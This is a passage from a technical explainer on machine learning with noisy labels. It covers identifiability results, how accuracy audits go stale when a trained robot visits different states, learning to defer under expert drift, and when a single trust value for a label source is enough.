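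Other methods rely on different assumptions instead of repeated labels. *MIND* (2026) assumes that every case mixes the same limited set of error patterns in its own proportions. It can then recover T(x) if the features the network learns also meet a further condition. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even error rates that do not depend on the case are unidentifiable without further structure.

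More data cannot always make up for unreliable labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that, when errors may depend on the case, any method that learns only from noisy labels has a worst-case risk at least proportional to the noise level. A few audited labels can therefore be more useful than many unaudited ones.

### Checking again after training

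As with the false grasps, training can change which states the robot visits, so the overall accuracy measured in an earlier audit can become outdated. Suppose a camera is right 95% of the time in clear positions and 30% of the time in obstructed ones. If the robot spends 10% of its steps in obstructed positions, the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. If training raises that share to 50%, the overall accuracy falls to 62.5%.

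The designer can detect this change without new audited labels by counting how often the robot visits each group. But the calculation assumes the accuracy within each group stays the same. The 30% might be an average of 15% in fully hidden positions and 60% in partly hidden ones. If the trained robot's obstructed steps are all in fully hidden positions, the overall accuracy falls to 55%.

A fresh sample from the trained policy can reveal such a shift. With 50 labels drawn at random, an accuracy of 62.5% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 88.5%. The designer should also compare the trust values with the measured accuracy in each group, because a learner that assigns 62.5% trust to every label would be right on average, but its trust would be far too low in clear positions and far too high in obstructed ones.

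The source itself can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for how long the expert has been working and whether their recent answers were correct.

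They tested it on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session as real annotators' accuracy did. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for standard learning to defer. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that pattern, adding up to 0.58 points during an unexpected drop in the expert's accuracy.

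Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when an expert recovers, because it receives only the answers it requests. The same applies to a robot that ignores its camera in obstructed positions. If someone moves the camera to a better place, the robot will keep ignoring good labels unless it continues to check a few of them.

### When one number is enough

A single trust value is enough if the error rate hardly varies across the states that matter, or if the audit is too small to show a difference. Suppose the 400-label audit finds 82% accuracy in clear positions and 78% in obstructed ones. This 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so there is little reason to use two values. Similarly, a single expertise value per demonstrator was enough in three of the four experiments with ILEED.

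Some learners do not need to know the error rate, because random errors at a constant rate below one half do not change the ranking of classifiers. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) notes that methods that assume error rates depend only on the correct label have also been effective in practice, even where the rates may vary from case to case.

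A constant weight may also be good enough when the error rate varies but stays below one half for both good and bad actions. If the learner judges each action separately from many independent labels, a constant weight makes it too cautious in some states and too confident in others, but the majority label is still likely to be right. But uneven errors can reverse a ranking if the learner adds up labels along a path.

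Using a constant trust value is dangerous when the source is usually wrong in some states the learner may reach. With a trust of 88.5%, each "right" label adds 2.04 to the log-odds that an action is good. In an obstructed position where the camera is correct 30% of the time, the same label should subtract 0.85. Before training, this error affects only one step in ten, but the false approvals can train the robot to enter those positions more often.
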